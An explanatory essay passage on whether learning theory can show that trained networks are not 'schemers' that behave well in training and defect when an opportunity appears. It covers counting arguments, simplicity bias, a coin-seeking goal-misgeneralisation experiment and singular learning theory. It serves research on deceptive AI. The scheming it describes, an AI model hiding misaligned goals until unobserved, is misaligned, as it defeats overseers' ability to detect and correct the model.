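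Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices an opportunity. This is some evidence against scheming, but networks can memorise individual wrong labels, so the tendency doesn't rule out abrupt exceptions.

One commenter cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The model learned to go right rather than seek the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of training episodes corrected this, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new data. Byrnes replies that such models were far too limited to scheme. A scheming model would also collect the moved coin, so extra examples wouldn't expose it in the same way.

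*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to a puzzle in geometry. Suppose we draw a random straight line across a circle that contains an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. Just as this chance depends on how we draw the line, the share of schemers among possible models depends on how training selects a model. According to the post, a count still provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how training works.

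Belrose and Pope's example shows conclusively that functions should not be counted equally, because training is strongly biased towards some of them. It does not show which goals that bias favours. The success of large networks on ordinary test data does not show this either, because a schemer would also do well on those data.

### Which explanations could help

Bounds on test error can't directly predict behaviour on unfamiliar data, because they assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. Accounts of which solution training selects could help in principle, since a model's parameters determine its output on every input. For the regression with two equal features, the theory of implicit bias predicts that training from zero gives weights of (½, ½), so the model should output 0.5 when the features are 1 and 0. Nobody can yet make such a prediction about the goals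 of a large model. Volume estimates like those of Scherlis and Belrose could in theory supply the weighting for a proper count of networks by kind of goal, but each estimate covers only the region around one trained network, not all the networks with a given kind of goal.

Hoogland hopes that singular learning theory will help researchers distinguish a deceptive model from an aligned one when both behave identically in training. The aim is to learn how training data shape a model's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. Developers could then choose data that produce the values they want.

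The results so far are more modest. Researchers have estimated the learning coefficient in real networks and linked changes in it to changes in behaviour. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how a model's parts respond to different kinds of token. It found a very similar large-scale structure in four small language models trained from different seeds, though the maps differed in some details that the paper doesn't explain. Similar structure doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and none of these results identifies a model's goals. The theory predicts a preference for solutions with a low learning coefficient, but a solution with an unwanted goal might have a lower coefficient than one with the intended goal.

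Simon and colleagues list "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" among the aims of learning mechanics. They argue that regulators need a clear description of what they regulate, and that the theory could identify the quantities that matter and support mechanistic interpretability. The theory's successes so far, such as predicting the test error of kernel machines and choosing learning rates for wide networks, don't concern goals or deception. Because the theory is meant to predict averages accurately, it could still miss a model that behaves well on nearly every input but badly on a few important ones.
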